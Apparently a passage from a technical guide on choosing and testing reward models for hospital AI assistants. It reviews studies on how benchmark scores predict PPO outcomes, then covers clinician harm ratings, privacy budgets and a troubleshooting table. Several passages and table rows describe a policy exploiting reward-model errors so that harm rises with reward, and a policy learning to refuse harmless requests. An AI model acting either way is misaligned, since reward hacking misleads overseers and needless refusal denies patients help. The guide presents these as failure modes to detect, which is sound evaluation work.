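In tests with 17 reward models, the benchmark was less good at predicting the results of reinforcement learning with PPO. Very low scores were some indication of a poor result, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of base models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from the policy's. Hospitals with different assistants therefore can't assume that a shared reward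 model will train all the assistants equally well.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the policy's own training prompts predicted the improvement better than RewardBench 2 scores did. They measured "true" quality with a separate reward model, so these results also depend on how well that model measures quality.

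They explain this partly by the fact that some errors barely affect training. Suppose the policy's answers score 0.5 on average, and the reward model gives 0.2 to a bad answer and 0.1 to a slightly better one. The order is wrong, but training discourages both answers because both scores are below average. Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that ignores such errors, and it usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. The hospitals would still need ordinary accuracy for a system that has to choose between those two answers.

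A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly, using creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's quality rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The ratings came from a larger model that agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

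Other results are more favourable to benchmarks, especially those that resemble the intended task. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found correlations above 0.8 between benchmark scores and PPO results on each quality it measured. Its ten reward models differed only in their base model and amount of training data, which probably made them easier to rank. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. A benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also found that a test based on each user's criteria predicted results better than earlier benchmarks.

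For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 for its own specialised benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The difference is too small to favour either benchmark. The study measured how closely the selected answers resembled counsellors' replies, which is little evidence of whether the answers were safe.

Checking a judge's reasons may help too. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of judges' verdicts on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also included their reasons correlated above 0.9 on all three benchmarks. Clinicians could similarly check a judge's explanations for calling answers dangerous, if it can write them.

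#### Measuring harm independently

None of these studies shows how well a reward model's accuracy on harm predicts the harm a policy does, so the hospitals have to test this themselves. They should start by having the reward model pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, which doesn't require training a policy, and look for dangerous answers that get picked more often as the number grows. They should then train a policy and save copies at regular intervals during training. Clinicians should rate each answer's harm and usefulness without knowing which version produced it. The usefulness rating is needed because a policy can avoid harm by refusing every request.

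If the reward keeps rising while the clinicians find more harm, the policy is exploiting the reward model, and the hospitals should return to an earlier version of the policy. They need to choose that version using one set of cases and report its results on another. Wu and colleagues reported the best of three saved versions by default, which makes results look better and can hide a later decline. A control run without the rewards, like that of Zhao and colleagues, would show how much of the policy's change comes from the reward model.

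### Repeating the runs without using up the privacy budget

The noise and the order of the data vary from run to run, so one good result may be luck. If the judges from five runs catch 90%, 88%, 91%, 60% and 89% of the answers that endanger suicidal patients, the average is 84%, but one judge is much worse than the others. The hospitals should report the worst run as well as the average.

On patient records, five private runs at each of ε=1, 4 and 8 would add up to ε=65 under the simplest accounting. The hospitals can instead do these runs on public safety data, divided into clients of the same sizes and with similar differences between their cases. This uses none of the patients' privacy budget and lets the hospitals choose the settings before they train once on patient records. The results may not fully apply to those records, because the patients' cases will differ from the public ones.

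Publishing test results on patient records also adds to ε, but reusing an old result does not, as *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes for a different system. Suppose the hospitals publish how many cases the model misses in each category of harm, and each patient supplies only one test case. At ε=0.5, the usual noise for such counts has a standard deviation of about 2.8 cases. That is about 1 percentage point of the miss rate for a category with 300 cases, but 14 points for one with 20. Twenty such reports would add up to ε=10.

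If each patient's records are used only for training or only for testing, the privacy losses from training and testing don't add up for any one person. But with noise of 2.8 cases, the hospitals cannot tell a perfect result from three misses. To show that a miss rate is below 1%, they therefore need either fictional cases or records from patients who agree to exact reporting.

### Making the decision and finding faults

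The hospitals should agree before the final run on what results would justify using the model. A reasonable rule is that it must catch clearly more of at least one serious harm than the best rival, do no worse on the others by more than an agreed margin, and train a policy that clinicians rate as safer. If a public model with written rules does equally well, it is the better choice because it uses no private training data. If the federated model falls short, the pattern of its errors can suggest where to look:

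| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Federated training does worse than pooled training on the same records, and more rounds don't help | Client drift, or separate averaging of the adapters' factors | Repeat with one local step per round, then with one factor fixed |
| Average accuracy is near 50%, with some groups far above it and others far below | Clients give opposite labels | Have staff from several hospitals label the same pairs, with the user's role included |
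| The largest group does well and the small ones do badly | Group imbalance | Give each group equal weight and compare the worst group's result |
| The model misses a rare harm only when training is private | Clipping or noise | On public data, repeat with clipping alone and noise alone |
| The model misses a rare harm even without privacy noise | Too few examples, or wrong labels | Count the patients who experienced it, review their labels and add fictional cases |
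| One patient's report has no visible effect on the private model | The privacy guarantee's limit on single reports | Ask for consent to have reviewers examine the case |
| The model does well on pairs, but the policy becomes more harmful as its reward rises | The policy exploits errors in the reward model | Have clinicians label the policy's highest-scoring answers and retrain the reward model |
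| The policy repeats one phrase, such as an apology | The reward model favours that phrase | Add the phrase to otherwise identical answers and compare their scores |
| Harm falls, but the policy refuses many harmless requests | The reward model has learned to prefer refusals | Test harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones |
| The shared judge improves one hospital's assistant but not another's | The assistants use different base models or prompts | Test the judge on each assistant's own answers |
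| Results vary widely between runs | Too little data, or too much noise for the number of weights | Repeat on public data with a linear final layer |
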